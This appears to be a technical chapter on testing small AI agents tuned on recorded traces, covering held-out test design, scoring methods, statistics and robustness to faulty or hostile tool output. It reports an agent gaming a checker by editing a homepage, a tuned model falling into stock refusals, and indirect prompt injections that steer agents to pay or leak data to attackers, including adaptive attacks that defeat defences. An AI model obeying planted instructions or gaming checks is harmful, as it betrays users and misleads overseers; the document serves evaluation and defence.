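*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test should differ from its training data. The test for an agent with one fixed task needs new examples of that task. If the agent must cope with change, those examples should differ systematically from the training examples. If it should handle any task in a domain, the test needs entirely new tasks. Of the 17 agent benchmarks the paper reviewed, only five had a suitable held-out set or planned to add one.

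WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, partly because its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, STeP opened a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding "/user/" and the name to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses.

*ToolLLM* (2023), an early project on training models to use thousands of online tools, had already tested three degrees of novelty: new instructions for familiar tools, new tools from a familiar category, and new tools from an unfamiliar category. For an agent tuned on traces, it helps to separate five kinds of change. The examples continue the train-booking case.

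| What is new | Example | What success shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Other cities and dates | The model has not just memorised particular answers |
| Goals | The cheapest train instead of the earliest | It can adapt a familiar procedure to a new aim |
| Tools | A ticket service with other names and settings | It can work from the tool descriptions |
| Workflows | Changing a booking, when the traces contain only new bookings | It can combine familiar actions in a new order |
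| Environments | A hotel company's system, with its own tools and rules | Some of its skill carries over to other systems |

The rows aren't strictly ordered by difficulty, and a test can change several things at once. *GenTool* (2025) separates two of these changes by testing seen and unseen requests with both seen and unseen tools. If a model fails only when the tool is new, the wording of the request is unlikely to be the cause.

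New details can make a test set look as if it contains new tasks. In *SimCRAFT* (2026), a project on agents that analyse satellite data, the 500 test traces share no coordinates, time windows or sensor settings with the training traces. But all 14,003 traces came from 162 original tasks, and the researchers sampled the test set to cover the same types of task. A model could therefore still pass by memorising procedures, though not by memorising places and dates.

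The official held-out tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulator, have a similar weakness. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports that they belong to the same six types as the training tasks, and that a 7B model tuned with an ordinary adapter solved 94.1% of them, more than the rule-based expert did. The researchers then tuned models on only three types (placing an object, cleaning and placing one, and examining one under a lamp) and tested them on new tasks of these types and on the three unfamiliar types, which involve heating an object, cooling one or placing two. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after tuning. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B scores are calculated from published differences.

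| Model | Familiar types | Unfamiliar types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3-8B | 8.2 → 98.6 | 0.0 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6 → 86.3 | 23.0 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 6.9 → 98.6 | 3.3 → 23.0 |

Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues write that performance collapses on the unfamiliar types, which fairly describes the difference between the two columns. The problem was poor transfer rather than forgetting, because tuning caused no measurable loss on those types. Two of the models improved on them, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 14 solved tasks to 13 out of 61.

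*Small agents should know what their tools do* takes its training traces from an office assistant and uses three test sets, each less like the training data than the last. The first has new tasks of the same kinds, and tuning raised a 4B model's success on them from 53% to 99%. The second adds unfamiliar kinds of task and distracting tools, and success rose from 52% to 81%. The third is an online shop whose 17 tools share no names or parameters with the office tools, and success rose from 74% to 83%. The gains were smaller on tests less like the training data, but the untuned model was already fairly good at the shop tasks, so it had less room to improve there.

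The same project shows why a developer needs at least one test from outside the training environment. Its first tuned model solved 99.4% of the familiar tasks, but its accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calls, fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The model had learned to say it had no suitable tool because some of the public training data contained stock refusals. Filtering out those refusals raised the score to 84.8%.

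When tasks fall into only a few groups, holding out whole groups can leave a test that misses an important skill. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, the ambiguous test questions came from two families, and neither required the agent's main method for resolving ambiguity. A developer with only five or six workflows could train several versions of the model, leaving out a different workflow each time, and average their scores on the omitted workflows.

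Even a well-separated test can miss what *Bad Genius* (2026) calls a benchmark-wide shortcut, which keeps working on new tasks because the benchmark presents them in the same way. For example, if the correct document is always the first search result, an agent that never looks at the second would pass on new tasks, new tools and perhaps new workflows. A test set written by other people offers some protection. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which trains models to turn written requirements into formal logic, adds about 200 requirements that people wrote without using the templates behind its training data.

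### Why matching recorded steps misleads

Running an agent takes time and a working copy of its environment. A less demanding test replays a recorded run. At each step, the model receives the recorded history and outputs an action, and a program checks whether that action matches the recorded one. The step score is the share of actions that match.

Scoring a run against a recorded sequence is a problem because most tasks have more than one good route. In an example from *BacktrackAgent* (2025), the agent completes three tasks on a graphical interface, but only one run matches the recorded sequence by screen position, and none matches when the text must match as well.

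*GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a numerical example of how training can make this worse. At some step, a model can choose the recorded action, another valid action or an invalid one.

| | Recorded action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Step score | Chance of a valid action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| After | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The step score doubles while the agent becomes much less reliable. Imitation training can cause this because it rewards only the recorded action.

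Matching rules can also be too loose. *Bel* (2026) examines a scoring script for agents that operate screens. The script accepts any point within 14% of the screen from the recorded point, whether the agent clicks there, hovers there or declares the task finished. It also skips steps where the right action was to stop, wait or go back, although stopping at the wrong moment can ruin a task.

A step score also gives little information about how errors are spread across tasks. For example, if ten tasks of ten steps each contain ten wrong steps in total, the step score is 90%. Nine tasks succeed if all the errors fall in one task, but every task fails if each has one error that can't be repaired.

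The earlier formula pᵗ assumes independent errors and no recovery. Under it, an agent that is right at 95% of steps completes about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Recovery can raise the completion rate a great deal. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates that a five-step robot task with 80% success per step succeeds 33% of the time without retries, and 91% of the time with up to five retries and a checker that is right 93% of the time. A replayed run can't measure recovery, because the model always continues from the recorded history, whatever it proposed at the previous step.

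Some researchers have found that step scores track success. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on agents that operate computers, lists several valid actions for each step and reports a clear positive correlation between step scores and success in live tasks of up to 15 steps. In *The Great March 100* (2026), robot models that predicted recorded movements more accurately also did better at physical tasks. Both studies compared different models, and the robot study had only three. Step scores may therefore be good enough to discard weak candidates early. Comparing checkpoints of one model as it trains on traces is harder, because training directly optimizes what the step score measures.

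### Loss and task success can move apart

Validation loss has the same weakness as a step score because it measures how well the model predicts recorded actions. In two experiments it was a poor guide, in opposite directions.

In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on successful traces from larger models, using several learning rates. They tested the resulting versions on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the ServiceNow business software. On new instances of familiar tasks, the version that was worst at predicting the larger models' actions was the best agent. On entirely new tasks, all versions became about equally good at predicting those actions, but one largely lost the ability to do the tasks.

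Caccia and colleagues read one model's runs to find out what had gone wrong. The model performed best after 5,120 training samples, but after 10,240 it completed only one task. Whenever the task was to change the current user, it began by clicking "a324", an element from the example in its prompt. It had also almost stopped writing out its reasoning. They suspect that the model lost some of its reasoning ability and that expert traces did not prepare it for the situations its own actions led to.

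Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues found the reverse when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on household and science tasks for up to 50 passes through the data, running the agent at regular checkpoints. In the household environment, validation loss usually bottomed out within the first few passes, then rose steadily, the usual sign of overfitting. Yet task success often kept improving, even on unfamiliar types of task, and in several cases peaked near the end of training, so stopping at the lowest loss would often have produced a worse agent.

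An agent can get more steps right even as its average loss rises. If it always takes its most probable action, it only needs the right action to rank first, while the loss depends on that action's exact probability. Suppose the recorded action has a probability of 0.60 at one step and 0.45 at two others, where a wrong action has 0.55. The agent gets one step right, and the average loss is 0.70. After more training, the recorded action's probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02. The agent now gets two steps right, but the average loss has nearly doubled to 1.34 because of the very low probability at the third step. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results.

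Training for longer can also make an agent worse. Success dropped sharply at some late checkpoints in their experiment, and the model of Caccia and colleagues got worse early in training. It is therefore better to run the agent on development tasks at several checkpoints and choose the one that succeeds most often.

### Scoring the final result

An end-to-end test starts every run from the same saved state, gives the agent its request and lets it work until it finishes or reaches a limit. A program then compares the final state with what the user wanted. For a train booking, it checks that the right ticket exists, that the agent paid for it once and that the user received the correct departure time.

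It also has to check what should not have changed. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a run succeeds only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The requested changes are present in the final state.
- The answer contains the required facts.
- Nothing unrelated to the request has changed.
- The agent obtained confirmation before any irreversible action, did not repeat actions such as sending an email, and read each record before changing it.

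The last condition covers both the result and how the agent reaches it, but the agent can still choose among safe routes. The extra conditions mattered in practice because, before tuning, the 4B model changed unrelated records in 10% of the office tasks and took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation across 498 tasks.

Checkers can have loopholes. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a WorkArena task to order hardware from a catalogue. Instead of using the catalogue, the agent edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. It passed the check, but the edit remained in the system and later caused other agents to fail. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) presents a systematic way to search for such loopholes. The method needs a start state that can be restored, a reference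 solution that passes, and an independent way to observe the side effect.

Restoring the state between runs prevents much, but not all, of this interference. For example, WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that this makes posting tasks more likely to fail when they run one after another, whatever the agent's ability.

### A worked example: an invoice agent

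Suppose a company tunes a small model on traces of an agent that processes invoices. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, compares the amounts and schedules the payment. The company builds three test sets, each with 200 tasks. The familiar set has new invoices but the same tools and steps. In the changed-tools set, the purchase-order tool has a new name and returns its fields in a different layout. The new-workflow set has credit notes, where the supplier owes the company money. The scores below are invented:

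| Test set | Untuned | Tuned | Effect of tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| Changed tools | 38% | 50% | +12 points |
| New workflow | 35% | 30% | −5 points |

The 45-point gain suggests that the model learned to process ordinary invoices. This row may be the only one that matters if the tools stay the same and other software routes credit notes away from the model.

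When the tools change, the tuned model's score falls by 35 points. The untuned model's score falls by only 2, so the changed tasks are hardly any harder in themselves. Subtracting one fall from the other gives the part that tuning added:

(85 − 50) − (40 − 38) = 33 points

Most of the model's gain from the traces therefore depended on details of the old tools. The tuned model is still 12 points better than the untuned one, so the company should probably keep it after a tool change while collecting new traces.

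On credit notes, the tuned model scores 30%, down from 35% before tuning. This suggests that the training failed to transfer and that the model may also have lost some of its earlier ability, for example by treating every document as a bill to pay. However, a difference of 5 points could easily be chance, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the changed tools.

### Other explanations for the same scores

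Before blaming overfitting, the company should check at least four other explanations.

| Explanation | How it could affect the scores | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting errors | The untuned model chooses correct actions that the software can't read | Count unreadable outputs and retest with examples of the format in the prompt |
| Leakage | Near-copies of training invoices raise the 85% | Remove matching templates or write new familiar tasks, then score again |
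| A harder test | The new sets contain more difficult tasks | Run the untuned model and the large model that produced the traces on every set |
| An early checkpoint | Training stopped during a temporary fall | Test several later checkpoints on development tasks |

Formatting errors can be very common in small models. In *Bel*, the scoring script could not find a readable action in 17% to 43% of an untuned 3B model's answers, depending on the test set. The model often copied a placeholder from the prompt or used the wrong kind of notation. It scored 58.5% on the steps where its answer was readable, but 50.4% across all steps when the researchers replaced each unreadable answer with the model's first readable alternative. The steps with unreadable answers were evidently harder, so scoring only the readable ones would overstate the model's performance.

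Examples in the prompt need care because they can teach the task as well as the format. In the household experiment, the untuned Ministral model solved none of the tasks of unfamiliar types without examples, 7.1% with four example traces of familiar types, and 62.8% with four traces of the unfamiliar types. For the invoice agent, examples of ordinary invoices would show the format without revealing how to handle a credit note.

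Leakage would change how to interpret the second row of the invoice table. If the tuned model scored 55% instead of 85% on new invoices of a familiar type, its score would fall only five points, to 50%, when the tools changed. The problem would then be memorised invoices or procedures rather than dependence on the old tools.

The results from Vattikonda and colleagues show why a tester should check the difficulty of each set. They distinguish held-out goals, which are new instances of the training tasks, from held-out tasks, which are entirely new. They use the first to measure reliability and the second to measure transfer. These are WorkArena success rates in per cent:

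| Model | Held-out goals | Held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.1 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (source of the traces) | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned on traces | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traces then reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 28.8 |

The model tuned on traces loses only 2 points on the new tasks, which would suggest nearly perfect transfer if both sets were equally hard. However, the new tasks were easier for the three larger models, which score 8 to 17.5 points higher on them than on the original tasks. Relative to the 70B model, the tuned model falls from 79% of its score to 60%. The untuned small model also did worse on the new tasks, but its scores are too close to zero to be good evidence of difficulty. Tuning clearly helped on both sets, by 20 and 22 points, but the size of the remaining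 transfer gap depends on whether the larger models or the untuned small model is used as the baseline.

The simplest explanation to test is that the checkpoint came too early in training. Ren and colleagues' 14B model lost instruction-following ability and then regained it with further training, and a small agent could do the same. If later checkpoints of the invoice agent score 40% on credit notes, the company stopped training too soon.

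### How many tasks a test needs

Song, Kwak and Chang (2026), in *String*, describe software that gives agents a single interface to many applications. They tuned four open models on traces from their own use of the system and tested each on the same 20 held-out tasks, some with apps that never appeared in training. The numbers of solved tasks were:

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
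| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 14 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 13 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 16 | 18 |

A score of 14 out of 20 is 70%, but another 20 tasks of the same kind could easily give a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 48% to 85% for 14 out of 20, and about 39% to 78% for the earlier score of 12 out of 20. The two overlap from about 48% to 78%, so the test can't show that the 4B model improved. Song and colleagues call the study an initial proof of concept and point out that each task is worth 5 percentage points.

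None of the four models got worse, which is mildly encouraging, but they were all trained on traces from the same deployment and tested on the same 20 tasks. The amount of text generated per task changed much more, falling by 52% to 79%, so the study gives stronger evidence of lower cost than of higher success.

Halving the width of the 95% confidence interval takes roughly four times as many tasks. At a success rate of 70%, the interval runs from about 60% to 78% with 100 tasks and from 66% to 74% with 500.

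The number of tasks can also overstate the evidence. AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, has a standard test set of 168 tasks, but *ExpHarness* (2026) notes that they come from 56 scenarios with three variants each. If an agent usually solves all three variants or none, the test is closer to 56 independent tasks than to 168. The confidence interval should then be calculated with each scenario as one unit.

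### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, because the model may sample its words at random or a live service may respond differently. *AI Agents That Matter* reran published agents five times and found that many published scores were higher than the best of the five reruns. One run per task is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a model.

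Repeated runs also distinguish between agents with the same average score. One agent might always solve the same 70% of tasks and never the rest, while another has a 70% chance of solving any task on each run. Over five runs, the first would solve 70% of tasks every time, and the second only about 17% (0.7⁵). For payments, the first is much easier to manage, because the company can learn which invoices to send to a person. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, measures this consistency by reporting the share of tasks an agent solves in at least a given number of trials.

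Running each of 20 tasks five times gives a better estimate of performance on those tasks, but still covers only 20 situations. The tester should therefore average the runs for each task first and then calculate the uncertainty across tasks.

Rerunning the untuned model also helps show how much scores vary when nothing has changed. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) does this within every comparison. If two runs of the same model differ by 4 points, a 5-point improvement after tuning is weak evidence that the tuning helped.

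The tester should run the tuned and untuned models on the same tasks and compare their results task by task. The McNemar test uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't, because tasks that both solve or both fail give no evidence about which is better. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solves such a task.

In the invoice example, a fall from 35% to 30% on 200 credit notes means a net loss of 10 tasks. The strength of the evidence depends on how that loss arises:

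- If the tuned model fails 14 tasks that the untuned one solved and solves 4 new ones, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.
- If it fails 30 and solves 20 new ones, the figure is about 20%.

The scores are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only percentages leaves out information readers need. In the *String* study, which had 20 tasks, a model would have to gain at least six tasks and lose none for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the largest gain was three.

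Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues use the McNemar test together with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of those differences gives an interval for the effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* uses the bootstrap in the same way and warns that the intervals don't include variation between training runs. Training again on the same traces with another random seed can produce a noticeably different model, so a developer who wants to judge a training recipe should repeat the training too.

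### Using the final test once

A test becomes less reliable as developers use it to make decisions. If a company tests 20 equally good checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will probably be above the checkpoint's true success rate, because the company has selected for luck. The same happens when someone adjusts the prompt, the training mixture or the scoring rules after looking at test results.

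The developer uses separate sets of tasks for training, for choosing checkpoints and settings, and for the final test, which is run only after those choices are final. If the final test has a workflow that was absent from training, the development set used to choose checkpoints should have a different workflow that was also absent. Otherwise the developer may choose the checkpoint that is best at familiar tasks and worst at adapting to new ones.

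*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, gives a strict example of held-out testing. The researchers published their plan in advance. In one part of the study, they trained on 960 cases, set their thresholds on another 240 and ran the 400-case test only once.

Sometimes a clean test is no longer possible. After finding the leaked synonyms, *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* recorded a prediction that the score would fall without them, then ran the test. The paper describes the result as a single evaluation with earlier exposure, so readers can give it less weight.

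Reusing a test may do less harm than theory suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews evidence from image recognition, where researchers rebuilt two heavily used test sets from scratch. Models scored lower on the new versions, but those that improved on the old tests mostly improved on the new ones too. Those tests had thousands of images, though. Luck can affect scores much more on an agent test with 20 or 50 tasks, and a developer who reads the failed runs can fix each one by hand.

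A company that updates its agent every month will need more than one final test. It can hold back several batches of tasks, use a new batch for each major release, and then reuse the old batches as development data. Recent requests are a good source of test tasks because they include changes that nobody anticipated, as long as none of their traces were used in training.

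## Tests with faulty, misleading and hostile tool output

A held-out test can change every tool and workflow but still give the agent only tools that work and return trustworthy output. In real use, services time out, databases hold outdated records, and strangers write some of the web pages and emails that an agent reads.

Nearly every tool reply in a clean trace is true, complete and safe to act on, so a model trained on these traces gets almost no practice with faulty, misleading or hostile output. Developers often keep only successful runs, as Zeng and colleagues mostly did for *AgentTuning*, and this removes many of the runs where a tool failed. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) add that simulated training environments tend to assume clear requests and stable tools.

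Suppose that a share ε of the training steps follow a faulty or hostile reply. The loss is then

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_altered

When ε is close to zero, the second term hardly matters, so training does little to shape what the model does after a bad reply. Training may even discourage caution. If the large model never double-checked a price in the recordings, a small model that sometimes double-checks has a slightly higher loss than one that never does.

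### Four kinds of bad input

The right response depends on what is wrong with the input. These examples use the train-booking agent:

| Input | Example | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open failure | The ticket search returns a timeout message | Try again, use an equivalent tool, or stop and tell the user |
| Plausible but wrong value | The search returns last month's price | Compare it with another source before paying |
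| Misleading tool description | A tool described as the cheapest way to book adds a large fee | Check the tool's terms and replies, and stop using it if they contradict the description |
| Planted instruction | A station review tells the agent to send the traveller's details to a stranger | Treat the text as information, ignore the instruction, finish the task and warn the user |

Researchers call the last kind indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the agent through material it retrieves rather than by talking to it.

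Open failures are the easiest to notice, but the agent still has to choose between retrying, switching tools and stopping. Random failures test this choice poorly, because a fault may disappear on the next call and let an agent succeed by retrying blindly. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the situation fixed for a whole run. In some runs the original tool can still work, in others only a substitute can, and in the rest nothing can. In its simulation, a call that returns an error never takes effect, so retrying is always safe. A real booking might go through just before the connection drops, so an agent should check for an existing ticket before retrying.

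An agent can catch a wrong value only if something contradicts it, so the test has to include a clue, such as a second tool that returns the correct price. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) requires its faults to be recoverable, and *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires every altered task to still have a solution. Otherwise, a failure might come from the task rather than the agent. Impossible tasks need a separate score for stopping correctly. *Bench2Robust* uses such tasks in training but leaves them out of its results because the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for stopping.

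### One test from start to finish

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test of planted instructions. It simulates an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The first version combines 97 user tasks with a set of attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. A case in the bank could run like this:

1. The test software loads a saved state with accounts, past payments and files.
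2. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file.
3. The agent opens the file. The reply contains the real bill, along with added text that tells the agent to send money to another account.
4. The agent may read files and records, pay the bill once, and warn the user about the added text. It may not send money to the other account.
5. A program compares the final state with the starting state. It checks that the right payee received the right amount once, and separately whether the attacker received anything.

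Debenedetti and colleagues use a program for the last step because text that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

The tester can use the same case to test faults by replacing only the altered reply. The file tool might time out once, or the file might show a different amount from the supplier's email. The request, the permitted actions and the check on the payment stay the same.

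### Three scores

*AgentDojo* reports three numbers:

- Task success without interference is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has tampered with the replies.
- Task success under interference is the share of altered runs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful along the way.
- Attack success is the share of altered runs in which the attacker's goal is met.

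If the agent pays both the bill and the attacker, the run counts only towards attack success. The last two scores therefore add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of runs in which neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted. Tests with accidental faults have no attacker, so they need only the first two scores.

The following invented results, in per cent, show why a tester needs all three. The last column gives a useful extra check, the agent's success when a user openly asks for the attacker's task:

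| Agent | Task success, no interference | Task success under attack | Attack success | Attacker's task as an open request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Trusting | 80 | 50 | 35 | 90 |
| Careful | 78 | 72 | 4 | 88 |
| Timid | 78 | 6 | 0 | 88 |

The weak agent's slightly lower attack success rate doesn't show that it is safer than the careful agent. It can carry out the attacker's task only 5% of the time even when a user asks for it, so it may well be obeying most of the planted instructions it is able to follow. The trusting agent has the best score when nothing is wrong. Only the score under attack shows that the timid agent gives up whenever it sees something odd, so anyone could stop it from working by adding strange text to a page.

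*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that *AgentDojo* also checks whether the agent can complete the attacker's task when asked openly. This check matters most when a developer compares a model before and after tuning. Suppose tuning raises attack success from 3% to 9%, and success on the same task when asked openly from 5% to 90%. The agent has become more dangerous to deploy, but mainly because it has become more capable. It now follows a much smaller share of the planted instructions that it could carry out.

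Debenedetti and colleagues saw this effect in real models. The more capable models were easier to attack, which they attributed partly to weak models failing at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

### Small models with faulty tools

Early robustness tests changed the tools' names rather than their replies. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added typing errors to the names, replaced them with random strings or swapped them between tools, and scored only the agent's first use of a tool. ToolLLaMA-2-7B, tuned on more than 120,000 traces, chose the right tool in 70.5% of cases with the original names and 43.8% with several alterations combined. GPT-4 fell from 80.0% to 58.1%, while the average for three human students fell from 88.6% to 85.7%. The untuned Llama 2 was not tested, so it is unclear whether tuning on the traces made ToolLLaMA more sensitive to names.

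Later studies put faults in the tools' replies. After supervised training on clean data, the 3B model that Zhou and colleagues tested almost stopped recovering from failed calls, although its score on tests without faults barely changed. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which has more than 15,000 altered test cases, also found that success on clean tasks did not predict success on altered ones. Altered tool output caused especially sharp falls in success.

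Three other studies also tested models below 10 billion parameters before and after training on clean data. In *Bench2Robust*, each call in a set of customer-service tasks had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five random faults per run. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, added errors to tasks from a collection called ToolBench. *Learning to Act under Noise* combined failed, incomplete and misleading replies with confusing users. These are the scores in per cent before and after training:

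| Study, model size and training | Without faults | With faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Bench2Robust*, 4B, supervised | 65.3 → 65.3 | 23.2 → 24.0 |
| *Bench2Robust*, 4B, reinforcement learning | 65.3 → 64.9 | 23.2 → 23.0 |
| *PALADIN*, 8B, supervised | not given | 21.8 → 49.2 |
| *Learning to Act under Noise*, 8B, reinforcement learning | 19.3 → 28.6 | 14.9 → 22.1 |

The *PALADIN* figures are the share of failures the agent recovered from, and the figures in the last row are averages over six domains.

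None of these three studies found damage as severe as in the 3B model. In *Bench2Robust*, supervised training left the score almost unchanged with faults and unchanged without them. The training may therefore have had little effect on the model, and heavier tuning might have more.

In *PALADIN*, training on clean traces more than doubled the 8B model's recovery rate. The untuned model could hardly do these tasks, so it probably recovered more often because it had learned to operate the tools. The same kind of traces raised an initially stronger 14B model's task success from 37.5% to 60.4%, but lowered its recovery rate from 37.7% to 33.5%. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the runs, so the scores also depend on its judgement.

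Clean reinforcement learning appears fairly harmless in these results. *Learning to Act under Noise* stresses that the gains from this training shrink when the environment is noisy, and the average gain was indeed 9.3 points without noise and 7.2 with it. However, the model kept 77% of its ordinary score under noise both before and after training, so it improved at the tasks without becoming more fragile in relative terms.

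Large models also have trouble with faulty tools. In *AgentNoiseBench*, tool noise lowered GPT-5.2's success rate on customer-service tasks from 81% to 61%. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the drop after a failed call was larger for Qwen3-32B (37.7 points) than for Qwen3-8B (29.3 points). A tuned small model that handles faults badly may therefore have had the same weakness before tuning.

### Instructions in the prompt can help too

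A developer may be able to fix some of these failures without training. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues added a block of advice to the prompt. It listed how often runs had recovered from each kind of error with each tool, named possible substitutes, and gave rules such as retrying a failed tool at least once. They updated the recovery figures after each test run. They also trained the model by reinforcement learning with faults and this advice, then tested it with and without the advice on 402 held-out tasks. These are the success rates in per cent:

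| Model | No faults | Faults, no advice | Faults, with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 64.3 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with faults | 64.5 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 58.3 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with faults | 56.8 | 37.4 | 41.4 |

For the 4B model, the advice alone helped more than the training alone, but mainly with visible errors. In runs with server errors, the untuned model's success rate rose from 6.2% to 31.2% with the advice. In runs where a tool returned a figure that was wrong by 10% to 25%, the rate fell from 33.8% to 29.2% with the advice, but was 39.8% with both the advice and the training. Rules about retrying don't help an agent that hasn't detected an error, and a retry can return another wrong figure.

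These conditions were deliberately harsh. When only 5% of calls had faults, the untuned 4B model solved 53.2% of the tasks. Developers who know how often their own tools fail should test at that rate and at a higher one.

### Planted instructions in small models

The original *AgentDojo* study concentrated on large models, but later work has used its test on small ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, tested three models before and after training them to resist planted instructions. The scores are percentages:

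| Model | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.84 → 37.11 | 23.08 → 29.08 | 7.59 → 1.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.73 → 50.52 | 50.58 → 49.21 | 10.85 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.82 → 51.55 | 50.47 → 46.68 | 16.97 → 1.05 |

The scores before training show that small models can follow planted instructions without any tuning on narrow traces. Attack success is hard to interpret alone, however. The untuned Llama model had less than half the attack success of Qwen3-8B, but it also completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be because it was less able to complete tasks in general.

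To make the training data, Wang and colleagues took successful traces from 402 tasks and planted malicious instructions in about half of the tool replies. The correct next action stayed the same because the user's request had not changed. At each step, they sampled three actions from the small model, some of which followed the planted instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote reasoning that restated the user's goal, pointed out the planted instruction, and explained why the correct action was better than the sampled ones. They trained the small model on this reasoning and the correct action.

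Attack success fell to about 1% in all three models, but the two Qwen models became worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 59 of the 97 user tasks before training and 50 after. The protection also depended on the model writing out its reasoning. When the researchers switched reasoning off in the trained Qwen3-8B, attack success rose from 1.05% to 14.33%. A developer who disables reasoning to save money would need to repeat the security test.

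None of these experiments compares a small model's response to planted instructions before and after tuning on clean traces alone, so it is still unknown whether ordinary trace tuning makes small agents easier to hijack. It might, since the agents that Hahm and colleagues tuned on harmless traces carried out more harmful requests from users. But obeying a harmful user is a different failure from obeying planted instructions, and a model might have only one of them.

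A model's size and general ability are poor predictors of how well it handles faulty or hostile tool output. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on long tasks and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the differences depended more on model family and training than on capability.

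### Attacks and faults that were absent from training

A model can memorise a fixed set of attacks just as it can memorise tool names. If the test reuses wording from the training data, a low attack success rate may show only that the model recognises that wording. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore designed *AgentDojo* so that researchers could add new attacks. They argue that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack but fails against others.

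Wang and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attacker, a second language model trained by reinforcement learning to find attacks that work on the model under test. They used *InjecAgent*, a simpler benchmark in which the agent mostly responds to a single tool reply. Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist planted instructions, had an attack success rate of only 0.95% on *AgentDojo*. Against the adaptive attacker, the rate started low and eventually passed 60%. The benchmarks differ, but the rise during the attacker's training shows that the *AgentDojo* result greatly understated the model's vulnerability.

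The same experiment shows that adding attacked traces to the training data may not be enough. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on the same attacked traces and correct actions, with different amounts of written reasoning. These are the final attack success rates against the adaptive attacker:

| Reasoning in the training data | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None, only the correct actions | 60% |
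| The user's goal and the planted instruction | 65% |
| The same, plus a comparison with the model's own proposed actions | 17% |

Training the model only to imitate safe behaviour left it highly vulnerable to attacks written specifically for it. Training it on why its own proposed actions were wrong helped much more, although 17% is still too high for an agent that can send money.

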